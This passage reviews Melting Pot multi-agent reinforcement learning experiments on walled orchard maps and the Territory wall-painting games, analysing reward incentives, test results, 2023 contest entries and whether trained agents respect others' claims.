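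The poor results in Closed are harder to explain. The prosocial agents trained on the group's average return, which is also what the table reports. If they had behaved exactly like the selfish V-MPO agents, they would have earned 99.4 instead of 26.1. The shared reward therefore did not favor the lower score, which reflects a failure to learn.

Leibo and colleagues suggest two general reasons why prosocial agents underperformed across the suite. One is credit assignment, because when an agent's reward includes the harvests of fifteen others, it is hard to tell which of its own actions helped. The other is the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent collects reward from the others' work and never learns to do its own. Neither explanation is specific to Closed, and Leibo and colleagues did not test them there.

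The universalization test provides some indirect evidence that some agents were lazy. When copies of one prosocial V-MPO policy filled every place, the average return fell from 26.1 to 8.9 in Closed but stayed at about 66 in Open. The prosocial agents in Closed had evidently come to depend on one another's different habits. This pattern would appear if a few agents harvested while the rest idled, but other divisions of labor would produce it too.

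The scarcity of early rewards may also have mattered, although this is conjecture. Agents that move at random find plenty of apples in Open and almost none in Closed, presumably because they seldom wander through a doorway. A selfish agent that gets into a room receives a full point for each apple, while a prosocial agent receives a sixteenth of a point, mixed in with everyone else's rewards. The prosocial agent also has no private gain from keeping others out, so it may never learn to guard the room, the step that makes restraint easier to learn.

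### Aggressive strangers

Leibo and colleagues then tested the trained agents alongside strangers that were quick to zap. The table shows the V-MPO agents' average returns.

| Players | Closed, selfish | Closed, prosocial | Open, selfish | Open, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 trained together | 99.4 | 26.1 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| 14 with 2 strangers | 96.8 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| 10 with 6 strangers | 91.4 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
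| 4 with 12 strangers | 81.2 | 4.7 | not tested | not tested |

Two strangers were enough to wipe out most of the benefit of shared reward in Open. The prosocial agents had learned restraint among partners that were also restrained, and the strangers harvested whatever the others left. Selfish agents in Closed lost little, because an agent that controls a doorway doesn't depend on others' restraint. They had also trained against other selfish agents, so they had already learned to fend off intruders.

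The exploiters, which used A3C, did much worse than V-MPO in Closed. They earned 36.1 with two strangers, 29.3 with six and nothing when visiting twelve. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures in some other games to the exploiter facing strong opponents from its first episode, whereas agents that train together improve at the same pace. The same may be true here.

The four visitors who averaged 81.2 may have reached empty rooms first or driven out the occupants. Their score is not evidence that they deferred to earlier arrivals.

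Later training methods have made restraint in Open less fragile. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested five copies of one trained agent in Open with two visitors that exploited their restraint. The five reached a normalized score of 1.63, on a scale where the best reference agent usually scores 1. But that was the best agent from ten training runs, and the scale overstates performance on this map. Leibo and colleagues found that exploiters make a poor upper bound in Open because they harvest selfishly.

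### Two entrances and an invisible line

An agent in a Partnership room depends on its partner to guard the other entrance. The partner also competes for the apples inside, so the two face a smaller version of the problem that one-door rooms remove. Selfish V-MPO agents earned only 21.1 here, not much more than in Open. Prosocial agents earned 45.3, but copies of a single prosocial policy earned 12.6, so the prosocial agents' success depended on a particular mix of partners.

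The designers wanted to test whether an agent could cooperate with an unfamiliar partner in such a room. They needed bots that would guard one entrance and harvest sustainably, but they knew from earlier work that their agents seldom learned to do so. They therefore laid a line of invisible tiles down the middle of each room and penalized the bots for crossing it during training. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall. Each half-room then worked like a room in Closed, with one entrance and one harvester, and the bots learned to guard it and let its apples grow back. Leibo and colleagues call them "good partner" bots. The penalty does not apply in the tests, but the bots no longer learn at that stage, so they still keep to their own side.

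The designers chose the boundary and used rewards to train the bots to respect it, so it did not emerge from the bots' interactions. A recording of two such bots would still look like a peaceful division of property, because each leaves ripe apples on the other's side even though no wall blocks the way. The penalty depended only on where a bot stepped, not on whether anyone was using the other half, so the bots had no reason to learn to distinguish a partner's apples from unclaimed ones. A bot alone in the room would probably leave half the apples unpicked.

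Selfish V-MPO agents earned more among aggressive bots than among good partners. Four of them earned 35.1 each when they joined twelve good partners, and 102.4 each when they joined twelve aggressive bots that harvested unsustainably. The designers had expected the second test to leave visitors with no good options, but an exploiter earned 224.4 in it. The result shows that an agent can score well in Partnership without working with a partner. One possible explanation is that the good partners were better at keeping visitors out, while the aggressive bots removed one another from the rooms, but Leibo and colleagues did not investigate this.

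### The 2022 maps and later results

In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues revised the tests, cutting groups from sixteen players to seven and starting some players inside the rooms instead of outside. In Partnership, zapped players always reappear outside and have to return through a guarded corridor. The researchers also added "pacifist" bots, which never zap, because their training penalized it, but strip any patch they can reach.

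Starting inside a room gives a player both an unearned prior claim, much like the owner's in the Hawk-Dove game, and a strong firing position. Either could explain its success in holding the room. The pacifist tests do not show which, because trained agents start inside and the pacifists come from outside. Putting pacifists inside and armed agents outside would be more revealing, because if the armed agents left a pacifist's room alone, the threat of its beam could not be the reason.

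The walls also make a weak beam more useful. The beam here is much weaker than the one of 2017. It reaches three squares and a victim returns after four steps, according to meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, the documentation for an independent port of the games. An absence that short hardly matters in the open, but a player zapped out of a room may lose the room. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a Harvest game in which a hit only moves the victim to a random starting point. Under all but two of the training methods, agents nearly stopped using the beam as training went on.

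Some recent work uses the walled maps to study questions other than defense. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives four players in Partnership the goal of collecting an apple without ever being zapped, so they have little reason to hold a room. Guo and colleagues offer a more useful comparison in SocialJax, which rebuilds all three maps for seven agents. They varied how much of its reward each agent shared. At a ratio of 0.25, another agent's apple counts a quarter as much as one's own, so each of the seven agents keeps 40 percent of its reward and gives 10 percent to each of the others.

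| Map | No sharing | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

Guo and colleagues point out that these returns are not directly comparable with Melting Pot's, but the pattern is quite different. Walls barely helped selfish agents, which left fewer than two apples on the map on average. Evidently, agents do not always learn to defend a room even when one agent could defend it alone. Full sharing, which had failed in Closed in 2021, gave the best results on every map. This supports the view that the prosocial agents' earlier trouble came from how they learned rather than from a conflict between shared reward and walls. The learning algorithm, group size and form of the agents' observations all differ between the two studies, so it is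 unclear which of these caused the different results.

The walls did reduce how much sharing the agents needed. A ratio of 0.25 nearly tripled returns in Closed and barely changed them in Open. Guo and colleagues also mixed selfish agents with cooperative ones. In Open, a single selfish agent badly hurt all the others by eating the last apples in each patch. In Closed, it took more than one selfish agent to do this, because an agent that had stripped one room still had to find the entrance to the other. Walls can therefore protect apples by slowing selfish agents down, even when no agent is guarding the entrance.

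## The rules of the Territory games

In Melting Pot's Territory games, the walls are the resource, whereas in the orchards they stand between the players and the food. Each player has its own color and earns reward by painting walls in that color, so any player that can see a wall can also see whose it is. The apples in the commons game had no such mark. Leibo and colleagues released two Territory games, Open and Rooms, in 2021. Agapiou and colleagues changed the rules in 2022 and added a third game, Inside Out.

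### How a wall becomes property

At the start of an episode, the walls are gray, and players cannot walk through them. Each player carries a paintbrush and claims a wall by touching it with the brush or by flinging paint up to two squares ahead. Wet paint is dull and earns no points. If nobody paints over it for 25 steps, it dries, turns brighter and becomes active. From then on, the player has a 1 percent chance of receiving one point from that wall at each step, so 30 active walls together yield about one point every three steps.

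Painting a wall takes time but has no other penalty. Under the published rules, an agent can take a rival's painted wall with a single touch, just as it can claim a gray one, and both give the same reward after the same wait. The main reason to prefer the gray wall is that the owner of a painted one might respond. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a hard-coded entry for Rooms that headed for the nearest wall within reach that was either unclaimed or in a rival's color.

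Paint reaches two squares, so when two players stand on opposite sides of a wall two squares thick, each can paint the other's side as well as its own, without crossing over or hurting anyone. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a player might reasonably take a neighbor's painting of its side as somewhat aggressive, though less so than gunfire.

Players also have a zapping beam. Two zaps destroy a wall, leaving open floor that anyone can cross but nobody can claim again. Two hits on a player remove that player for the rest of the episode, and all its walls immediately turn gray. In the commons game, a removed player returned after 25 steps.

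According to *Territory*, a documentation page for the independent port meltingpot-pz, the first hit freezes the victim. A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also says a zap in Inside Out immobilizes the other agent for a set number of steps, but neither source gives the number. In Allelopathic Harvest, another game in the suite, a freeze lasts 25 steps and a shooter waits only four steps between shots. If the Territory games use similar values, an attacker that lands one shot at close range can usually land the second before the victim moves, so the two-hit rule gives little protection.

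These are the rules of 2022. In the 2021 version, a claim took 100 steps to become active, and a single hit removed a player. The reward rate was the same, and destroying a wall also took two zaps. Google DeepMind's *Releases*, the project's change log, lists no later change to the Territory rules up to version 2.4.0.

### What a claim is worth

Suppose a player claims a wall at step 100 under the 2021 rules, when episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The wall becomes active at step 200 and can produce reward for the remaining 800 steps, so it is worth 8 points on average. If a rival repaints it at step 500, the owner keeps the 3 points already earned. The rival has to wait until step 600 and can then expect 4 points. The remaining point is lost because the wall produces no reward during the wait. If the rival destroys the wall instead, the owner still keeps 3 points, but nobody gets the other 5.

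Agapiou and colleagues give no episode length for the Territory games, so the right-hand column below uses the 2021 length of 1,000 steps and changes only the wait.

| What happens to a wall claimed at step 100 | 100-step wait (2021) | 25-step wait (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps it to the end | owner 8 | owner 8.75 |
| Rival repaints it at step 500 | owner 3, rival 4, lost 1 | owner 3.75, rival 4.75, lost 0.25 |
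| Rival destroys it at step 500 | owner 3, lost 5 | owner 3.75, lost 5 |

The owner loses 5 future points however it loses the wall, under either wait, but a rival that repaints the wall captures 80 percent of those points under the longer wait and 95 percent under the shorter one. The gap between these shares widens toward the end of the episode. At step 850, a dry wall can earn its owner only 1.5 more points, and a rival that repaints it then can expect 0.5 points under the longer wait and 1.25 under the shorter. The 2022 change therefore reduced the points the group loses when a rival seizes a wall and gave rivals more incentive to seize one.

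The incentive to seize walls grew more than these totals suggest, because the agents of 2021 and 2022, like those of 2017, discount future rewards by 1 percent per step. With plenty of time left, a dry wall that an agent expects to keep is worth about 1 point to it now. A wall it has just repainted is worth 0.37 points if the first reward comes after 100 steps and 0.78 if it comes after 25, so the shorter wait more than doubled the discounted value of a seizure.

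The owner can also take the wall back. Suppose the rival repaints it at step 500 and the owner paints over the rival's color at step 520. The rival earns nothing under either rule, because its paint never becomes active. The owner's new paint also has to become active, so the owner loses 1.2 points of income under the longer wait and 0.45 under the shorter. If the two keep repainting the wall before the paint becomes active, neither earns anything from it.

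The wait therefore determines how often an owner has to return to its walls. Under the 2021 rules, an owner that passed every wall at least once in 100 steps could undo any theft before the thief profited. Under the 2022 rules, it has to pass every wall at least once in 25 steps. That leaves less time for claiming new walls, and a player can defend fewer walls by patrol alone. The shorter wait also helps owners in one way, because an owner that gets back in time loses less than before.

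How an episode ends also affects agents' incentives to seize resources. If agents can learn that it stops at step 1,000, seizing a resource in the last 25 steps is pointless, and an owner has less time to retaliate as the end approaches. Some other games in the 2022 suite last at least 1,000 steps and then have a 10 percent chance of ending after every further 100 steps. If Territory episodes end in a similar way, a new claim always has some expected value, and an agent that seizes a resource can never be sure that the owner has no time left to retaliate.

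### Removing the owner

Removing a neighbor frees all its walls at once. If two players each hold 20 dry walls at step 500 of a 1,000-step episode, each can expect 100 more points from them. A player that removes the other and repaints the 20 freed walls at a steady pace between steps 500 and 540 gains about 91 points with the 25-step wait and 76 with the 100-step wait. But if it loses the fight, it loses the 100 points its own walls would have earned.

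If both sides are equally likely to win, an attacker loses an average of 4.5 points under the shorter wait and 12 under the longer one. The loser of a fight loses more than the winner gains, so this game, unlike the commons game, meets the Hawk-Dove condition for an ownership convention.

Attacking is a better bet for a player that has little to lose. A player with only five walls risks 25 points for the same 91-point prize, so it gains 33 on average by attacking if the odds are even. They may not be, since whoever fires first has an advantage. That advantage must have been greatest in 2021, when one hit was enough to remove a player. Even under the two-hit rule, a team in the 2023 contest argued that players in Rooms should be extremely aggressive, because a removed player never comes back and the survivor can occupy a large share of the walls. The same team also recognized that attacks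 among its own agents would be damaging.

The two changes of 2022 work against each other. The shorter wait makes a neighbor's walls more valuable to an attacker, while the second hit makes it harder to get rid of the neighbor. If agents from 2021 and 2022 behave differently, one cannot tell from the comparison alone which change was responsible.

### Three maps

The maps differ in how much they help players agree on borders. The sizes below are calculated from the full-map images in meltingpot-pz, where each square is 8 pixels wide.

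| Map | Players | Size in squares | Squares per player | Where players start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9 | 39 × 23 | 100 | close together, away from the walls |
| Rooms | 9 | 21 × 21 | 49 | each in a separate room |
| Inside Out | 5 | 23 × 23 | 106 | around the outside of a maze |

In Open, no player starts with a natural claim to any part of the map, because they all begin near one another in an open space, some distance from the walls, and have to spread out. Some parts of the map have more walls than others, so dividing the space equally would not divide the reward equally. If several agents have learned to head for the richest part, they will meet there. An agent that ends up in a poor part has few walls to lose, so it has more reason to attack.

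Rooms starts with borders already in place. Leibo and colleagues describe the rooms as strongly suggesting a partition, and a player can achieve it by painting the walls around itself and staying put, without knowing that its neighbors exist. Peace between players in Rooms is therefore weak evidence that agents recognize one another's property, at least until a player has a way into another room and an incentive to use it. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, list territoriality and "resisting temptation" among the behaviors that the game might bring out.

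The temptation comes from several neighboring rooms. The map of Rooms wraps around, so a player that leaves by one edge comes back at the opposite one. If the nine rooms form a three-by-three grid, as the dimensions suggest, every room borders four others, even those at the corners of the map. In the contest appendix, agents could typically see four of the other eight players at the start, which is consistent with this layout.

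A player's paint can reach the far side of a shared wall, but the player has to break in to take walls deeper inside a room. Where the shared wall is two squares thick, breaking in destroys two walls. If one of them was the raider's own dry wall, the raider gives up 5 points at step 500 and has to seize at least two of the neighbor's walls, at 4.75 points each, to come out ahead. A single unguarded room would easily make up for that loss, so the loss discourages small raids more than large ones.

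Inside Out generates a new maze of walls for every episode, so agents can't use borders they memorized in earlier ones. The five players have to move inward from the maze's edge to claim territory, and they soon run into one another. Agapiou and colleagues expect successful agents to quickly reach tacit agreements about the borders between their territories.

Such an agreement can arise without any respect for claims. If every agent simply paints the nearest gray wall, the five will meet somewhere between their starting points, leaving the walls divided fairly neatly. An agent's behavior is more informative once no gray walls are left nearby and the closest wall belongs to someone else.

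### How one invasion can spread

Leibo and colleagues designed Rooms with a chain of invasions in mind, and Agapiou and colleagues repeat their account almost unchanged. If player A breaks into B's room to add B's walls to its own, A's room is left unguarded. C, on A's other side, then has a reason to move in, which would leave C's own room open to the next neighbor, and so on around the map.

The damage accumulates because each breach destroys walls that would have produced reward until the end of the episode. The gap is permanent, so the players can't restore the old separation even if they all return to their own territory. If player A removes player B, B's walls produce no reward until someone repaints them and the paint dries. Agapiou and colleagues add that a player can set off the same sequence by taking over an inactive neighbor's space, because it then holds more territory than it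 can easily defend.

This is an argument about incentives rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that C would enter A's empty room even though the walls still carry A's color. If C respected that claim, it would stay out, and the invasion would go no further than B. Leibo and colleagues call it rational for C to go in, which implies that A's presence had been keeping C out and that peace in Rooms depends on each player being at home.

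Agents can also lose reward by avoiding conflict. The documentation for meltingpot-pz warns of truces in which each agent paints a small, safe corner and leaves the valuable walls in between unclaimed. The map would look peacefully divided, but the group would earn less than one that had settled who gets the middle.

### Claims without a defender

Color makes a claim visible, but it shows only who painted the wall last. Once the new paint has dried, a stolen wall looks exactly like one that its owner painted first. The networks in these experiments have memory, so a player that saw the theft might remember it, but a player that arrives later cannot know about it. An agent that avoided every wall in another player's color would be deferring to whoever currently holds the wall, including a thief.

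The removal rule leaves a bigger gap in what the games can test. When an owner is removed, its walls turn gray, so players never encounter a wall whose owner can no longer defend it. An owner that has only walked away keeps its color on its walls, and researchers can watch whether the neighbors take them. But that owner may return and shoot, so neighbors that leave the walls alone may do so only to avoid retaliation. The inactive players in some Melting Pot tests don't fill this gap, because they never paint anything.

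Experimenters could close the gap by keeping a removed player's walls in that player's color and letting others repaint them for the usual reward. They would have to both train and test the agents under this rule. Agents from the standard game have seen another player's color only while that player was still in the game, so they might avoid the walls out of habit. Agents trained under the new rule could learn that these walls are safe to take. If they used up the nearby gray walls and still left the removed player's walls alone, they would be giving up reward even though no owner was left to punish them.

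## How trained agents divided the Territory maps

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of nine agents on the Open and Rooms maps with A3C, V-MPO, and the prosocial version of V-MPO, the same three algorithms as in the orchards. The table gives the average return per agent for each algorithm, with the exploiters and random play for comparison.

| Map | Players | A3C | V-MPO | V-MPO prosocial | Exploiter | Random moves |
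|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 9 trained together | 236.3 | 54.4 | 233.3 | – | 10.4 |
| Rooms | 9 copies of one policy | 230.2 | 56.0 | 220.6 | – | 10.2 |
| Rooms | 8 with 1 aggressor | 186.4 | 128.0 | 161.5 | 203.8 | 9.1 |
| Rooms | 1 among 8 aggressors | 27.3 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 273.4 | 1.8 |
| Open | 9 trained together | 77.3 | 62.6 | 23.0 | – | 4.8 |
| Open | 9 copies of one policy | 63.0 | 57.7 | 25.6 | – | 4.9 |
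| Open | 8 with 1 painter | 53.1 | 40.5 | 17.1 | 45.1 | 4.7 |
| Open | 1 among 8 painters | 60.4 | 94.2 | 39.0 | 60.5 | 7.5 |

The strangers in Rooms were aggressors. They trained for the ordinary Territory reward, but alongside agents whose rewards encouraged zapping and destruction, so they learned to fight as well as paint. The strangers in Open ran around claiming as many walls as they could, often painting over one another's, but they seldom fired. Because the strangers differed, comparing the two maps does not show how much the rooms themselves protected anyone.

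### Peace among familiar neighbors

The A3C agents in Rooms settled into a division that earned high returns. With the 100-step wait of 2021, a wall could bring in at most nine points per episode. Their average return of 236.3 means the average agent held about 26 dry walls at a time during the last 900 steps. Agents could hardly have held that many if they had spent the episode destroying walls or repainting each other's.

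The division also held up in the universalization test, where the average fell by only six points. Leibo and colleagues included this test to expose overly aggressive policies, but it is less demanding in Rooms because each copy starts in its own room. In Open, where players start close together, the copies earned 63.0 instead of 77.3. The division there seems to have depended partly on the agents having different habits, such as heading for different parts of the map.

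A single aggressor in Rooms lowered the A3C residents' average from 236.3 in self-play to 186.4. The eight residents together lost about 400 points, which is what one or two whole rooms bring in. The same average could have resulted from the aggressor taking some walls from several neighbors before they drove it off, or from it wiping out one or two neighbors and leaving the rest alone.

The best of the six kinds of trained agent at visiting eight aggressors was A3C, which earned only 27.3. The others earned between 4.3 and 15.3. An agent with 26 dry walls earns 27 points in about 105 steps, so a visitor would get A3C's score if it painted its room at once and lost everything soon after step 200, or if it held three walls for the whole episode.

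A visitor could do well in this test, since the exploiter earned 273.4, ten times as much. That score is higher than the average agent's among familiar partners and is about what a player would earn by holding 30 dry walls throughout. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the aggressors are likely to fight among themselves, so a visitor can wait for a battle to end and then claim the loser's walls, which have already turned gray. The exploiter could therefore have expanded far beyond one room without repainting any wall that belonged to a player still in the game.

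The trained agents' failure is probably related to how their partners behaved during training. If nobody attacks, agents get little practice at defending themselves, and Leibo and colleagues warn that a group can keep a fair division while forgetting how to defend it. A team in the 2023 Melting Pot contest saw something similar in Allelopathic Harvest, where its agents earned reward for planting red berries and for zapping players that planted other colors. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the agents soon all planted red, had nobody left to zap, and forgot that zapping was worthwhile. The team had to add players that moved at random to preserve the skill.

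The painters in Open seldom fired, but one painter lowered the A3C residents' average by 31 percent, compared with 21 percent for one aggressor in Rooms. The maps differ too much for a precise comparison, but a player that keeps passing through can stop many walls from drying.

Leibo and colleagues say that the residents' best response is often to zap the painter early, so that it can't disrupt how they divide the walls. A high score in this test can therefore come from eight agents removing a newcomer and sharing the walls it had claimed, so it isn't evidence that they tolerate or respect the newcomer.

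V-MPO agents that visited eight painters earned 94.2, well above the 62.6 they earned among their own partners. The exploiter earned only 60.5. Leibo and colleagues write that a visitor can run around claiming and reclaiming walls like everyone else, or hold one area and zap anyone who comes close, which they expect to earn more. The V-MPO score could come from successful guarding or from painting faster than the others.

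### A conquest that barely changes the average

These returns do not show whose walls an agent took. To see how much this matters, suppose each of nine agents in Rooms has 26 dry walls and is on track to earn 236 points. At step 500, one agent breaks through a wall two squares thick into the next room, destroying one of its own walls and one of its neighbor's. It then repaints the neighbor's other 25 walls and keeps them.

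The victim loses 130 points. The conqueror gains only 100 from the repainted walls, because they earn nothing for the next 100 steps, and loses 5 from its own broken wall. The group therefore loses only 35 points in total, and the average return falls from 236 to 232. This drop is smaller than the difference between the A3C agents' self-play score and their copies' score. A group with one complete conquest per episode could therefore have almost the same average return as a peaceful group.

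The equality measure from the commons game would work better, falling from 1 to about 0.90 in this example. But the same drop could result from either a conquest or a bad start, in which one agent was slow to paint and another claimed the walls it had missed.

Event records could, in principle, distinguish these cases. Melting Pot games record events such as one player zapping another, and the designers can select events by player identity or location. They used such events to train the strangers. The same records could show how often an agent repainted another player's wall, and how far away the owner was at the time.

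For some of the tests, Leibo and colleagues also calculated the background players' average return and how equally those players' returns were distributed. Across the suite, background players earned more on average when the visitors were prosocial agents. The researchers left out every test in which background players were a minority, because there were too few of them to measure reliably. The two measures therefore don't cover the situation in which eight agents from one group meet a single outsider and can take everything it has.

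### A group that earned more with an aggressor in it

Selfish V-MPO agents earned 54.4 in Rooms when they played with their training partners, less than a quarter of what the A3C agents earned, while prosocial V-MPO agents earned 233.3. Shared reward is a plausible reason for the difference. A selfish agent gains points by repainting a neighbor's dry wall early enough, even though the group loses one point while the new paint dries. A prosocial agent receives a ninth of every player's reward, so it loses a ninth of a point from the same seizure.

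A prosocial agent therefore does best to leave all painted walls alone and look for gray ones. In a recording, this behavior would look like respect for property, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because taking a painted wall would not benefit the agent.

Selfish agents can divide Rooms well without shared reward, as the results for the other two algorithms show. Selfish A3C agents earned 236.3 and prosocial ones 199.4, while selfish OPRE agents earned 220.3 and prosocial ones 112.2. In Open, prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones with all three algorithms. There was only one training run per algorithm, so the low V-MPO score in Rooms may also come from a bad run.

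V-MPO agents earned more in total when an aggressor replaced one of the nine, so being easy victims does not fully explain their poor results. The remaining eight earned 128.0 each, or 1,024 points in total, while nine V-MPO agents without an aggressor earned 490 in total. The V-MPO agents may have been fighting one another, and the aggressor may have removed some of them early enough to let the survivors paint in peace. Alternatively, they may have left many walls unpainted unless something disturbed them. The returns fit both explanations.

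### Aggressive, inactive and tolerant strangers

In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues replaced these tests with 14 new ones: four for Open, four for Rooms and six for Inside Out. The tests come in pairs, one with a single stranger among trained residents and the other with a single trained visitor among strangers. There are three kinds of strangers.

Aggressive strangers now appear on all three maps, replacing the painters in the old Open tests. They learned aggression in much the same way as the earlier aggressors in Rooms. The designers recommend that agents defend themselves in Rooms. In Open and Inside Out, they say, agents may do just as well to abandon their walls and flee if there is unclaimed territory elsewhere. An agent can therefore pass these tests while doing the opposite of the Bourgeois strategy, in which the owner stays and fights.

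Inactive strangers, which never move, paint or fire, also appear on every map. When one sits among trained residents in Rooms, its neighbors can zap it and split the space among eight players instead of nine. Agapiou and colleagues want to see whether this extra space sets off a chain of invasions.

In the companion test, one trained agent plays with eight inactive players and can claim as much of the map as it has time to paint. For the version in Open, Agapiou and colleagues say it is rational to claim a very large share, perhaps after zapping all eight others at the start. This test helps interpret the first because residents might do well around a single inactive player by failing to notice it. If the same agents earn little when everyone else is inactive, they probably never responded to the opportunity.

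The designers' interpretation of a low score in Rooms is reasonable, but there are other possible causes. The inactive players have painted nothing, yet each was in its room from the start. An agent that respected occupancy would paint its own room and stop. It would earn far less than an agent that took over the map, and its score would look like that of an agent that had never learned to break a wall. The test could distinguish the two if it also included empty rooms, since an agent that entered only those would be responding to the occupants.

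Tolerant strangers appear only in Inside Out. They claim a moderate area, mostly put up with their neighbors, and sometimes defend themselves if attacked. Agapiou and colleagues call tolerance a good strategy when one of these strangers joins four trained residents, but say that one trained agent visiting four of the strangers can do well by claiming a large territory. The strangers are equally peaceful in both tests, so the advice changes only because of the numbers. A visitor surrounded by modest neighbors has plenty of room to expand, while four residents still have to compete with one another.

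The visitor's return rises whether it claims gray walls that the tolerant players have left or paints over theirs when they are out of range. The tolerant test would be the most informative of the 14 for this reference if researchers recorded where the visitor's walls came from. The owners are alive, have marked their walls, and rarely retaliate, so an agent that still took only gray walls would be giving up reward it could gain at little risk.

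Agapiou and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times per map. They plotted average return and its spread against training time, both for the training group and for saved versions of the agents in each test. These curves can show whether a group gets better with familiar partners while getting worse with strangers. Like the 2021 scores, though, they don't show why returns rise. Agents may have painted more gray walls, stopped destroying walls, or wasted less time on repainting.

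The best-documented failure was in Inside Out, where the exploiter visiting four aggressors did no better than an agent moving at random. The aggressors may have been too strong for a beginner, as with some earlier exploiters. In the matching tests on Open and Rooms, the exploiters beat random play. Players in Open also start without walls around them, so lack of shelter can't fully explain the failure. The maze in Inside Out changes in every episode, which may also have made learning harder.

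Random play also beat some trained agents in two tests, although most did better than random. The tests were visits to tolerant players in Inside Out and to eight inactive players in Rooms. The Rooms result is odd because a visitor that only painted its own room should easily outscore random moves, so respect for the other rooms can't explain why these agents did so badly. They may have been "lazy" prosocial agents, or agents whose learned behavior failed when nobody around them moved.

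### The 2023 contest and its passwords

Rooms was one of four games in the 2023 Melting Pot contest. The organizers published the four 2022 Rooms tests in advance and let teams practice on them. They ranked 23 finalists on 51 unpublished tests across the four games, running each test 80 times. Eight teams scored above 1, on a scale where 1 marks the best earlier reference agent. The ranking does not show how well a team did in Rooms, because it averages all four games. Trivedi and colleagues report that the top two teams excelled in some games and did very badly in others.

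The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote its rules by hand. At the start of an episode in Rooms, each of its agents turned around and fired paint in a fixed sequence. If a visible neighbor did not perform the same sequence, the agent classified it as a stranger. Agents that met later had to identify themselves by firing paint when they first saw each other. To guard against accidental matches, the team also treated any player that fired paint more than eight times as a stranger, since an agent has only eight other players to greet.

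After the greeting, each agent went to the nearest wall that was gray or in a stranger's color. At step 70, it began breaking through walls to reach more of them. It treated every square that a stranger could hit as an obstacle, and it tracked when strangers had last fired so it could attack while they couldn't shoot. If a stranger hit it, or if it had just fired, it retreated as far from visible strangers as it could.

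These agents respected only their teammates' claims. They left a teammate's wall alone whether or not the teammate was nearby, although repainting it could have raised their own return. They targeted identical walls in a stranger's color. The agents did no learning themselves. Their programmers had worked out that, because the contest scored the average return of a team's agents, repainting a teammate's wall would only lose points while the paint dried.

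A team called rookie combined neural networks with a similar password. Its agents first painted only the middle wall on each of the four sides, watched for neighbors that did the same, and then tried to take over the territory of those that didn't. The team had argued for extreme aggression, and the password kept its agents from attacking one another.

Trivedi and colleagues describe an episode in which such rules led two agents from the same team to kill the only stranger and then share the territory peacefully. A recording of only the second half would show a stable partition and no violence. Teams with high scores often left the background players with low returns, and the problem was worst among the hand-coded entries. The organizers had not expected anyone to exploit the difference between teammates and strangers, and they concluded that additional measures of welfare would have discouraged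 it.

### Rules that treat paint as ownership

The hand-coded entry from the team monkey_king came closer to the Bourgeois strategy. For the first 35 steps, its agents painted only the walls of their own room and avoided flinging paint through to the neighbor's side. Each agent then stood in the middle of its room and kept watch. If a neighbor painted over one of its walls, it repainted the wall and painted the neighbor's side as well. If someone started to break in, it went to the damaged wall, waited, and zapped the intruder as it came through.

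The agents became more expansionist as the episode went on. From step 100, they claimed any unclaimed wall next to their own room. From step 200, an agent that saw mostly gray walls in the room above broke in, attacked anyone inside, and painted the room in its own color. It then looked for another room with mostly gray walls.

Under these rules, a player owned a room by painting its walls rather than by occupying it. The room was safe from unprovoked invasion as long as the paint remained, even if its owner was away. A player that had sat in its room since the first step without painting had no protection. The rule was well suited to the published tests, in which the inactive strangers never paint. It would also have sent agents into the rooms of removed players, whose walls turn gray. Like the winning entry, it shows that a workable property rule for Rooms can be written in a few lines,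 but it is not evidence that reward learning would find one.

Other teams trained their agents and changed the rewards to get the behavior they wanted. The team Tess-v1 gave an agent 1 point for killing another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall, and subtracted 0.05 for destroying one. In three out of four training games, the learning agent played with only inactive players and could practice taking over the whole map. In the fourth, nine copies of the agent learned together, and capturing a wall that someone had already claimed earned nothing.

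This last rule removes the direct incentive to take a neighbor's wall. Agents trained this way might leave painted walls alone, much as the orchard bots kept to their side of an invisible line. But that restraint would come from the designers' reward, which was also larger for a kill than for any wall. The real game rewards stealing walls, so it's hard to predict what such an agent would do if it kept learning there.

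MeltingTeam didn't want its agents to be peaceful, but with the first settings it tried, they never left their own rooms. The team traced this to PopArt, the rescaling component from the earlier experiments. It was adjusting too quickly, and the agents got stuck in a behavior that earned a reasonably good reward. A smaller step size helped.

The team started from the settings that Agapiou and colleagues had published, so some of the 2022 reference agents may have stayed in their own rooms for the same reason. But the two training programs differed in other ways, and nobody appears to have checked. Still, the team's result is direct evidence that a neat partition in Rooms can come from poor exploration rather than restraint.

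MeltingTeam got its agents to explore by training them in stages. It began with one learning agent among eight inactive players and gave that agent a larger bonus for first claiming a wall than for reclaiming it. The agent learned to break walls and cover the map while ignoring the other players. Next, two such agents trained together among seven inactive players. They earned extra reward for new claims and for zapping each other, and lost reward for reclaiming walls, using a beam and being hit.

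The penalty for using the beam reduced the number of walls the agents destroyed. Adding a third or fourth learning agent brought only marginal improvement. With this procedure, the agents learned exploration and self-defense before they met a full set of active neighbors. The 2021 agents, by contrast, had eight learning neighbors from the first episode and could earn a good return without learning either skill.

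### A second network on Inside Out

More recently, Juan David Vargas and colleagues tested an architecture called MAPS on Inside Out, in a paper from the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). MAPS adds a second network that monitors the one choosing the actions. The second network places a high or low bet at each step and learns to bet high when the latest reward is above a running average. The researchers hoped that this self-monitoring would also help agents deal with others.

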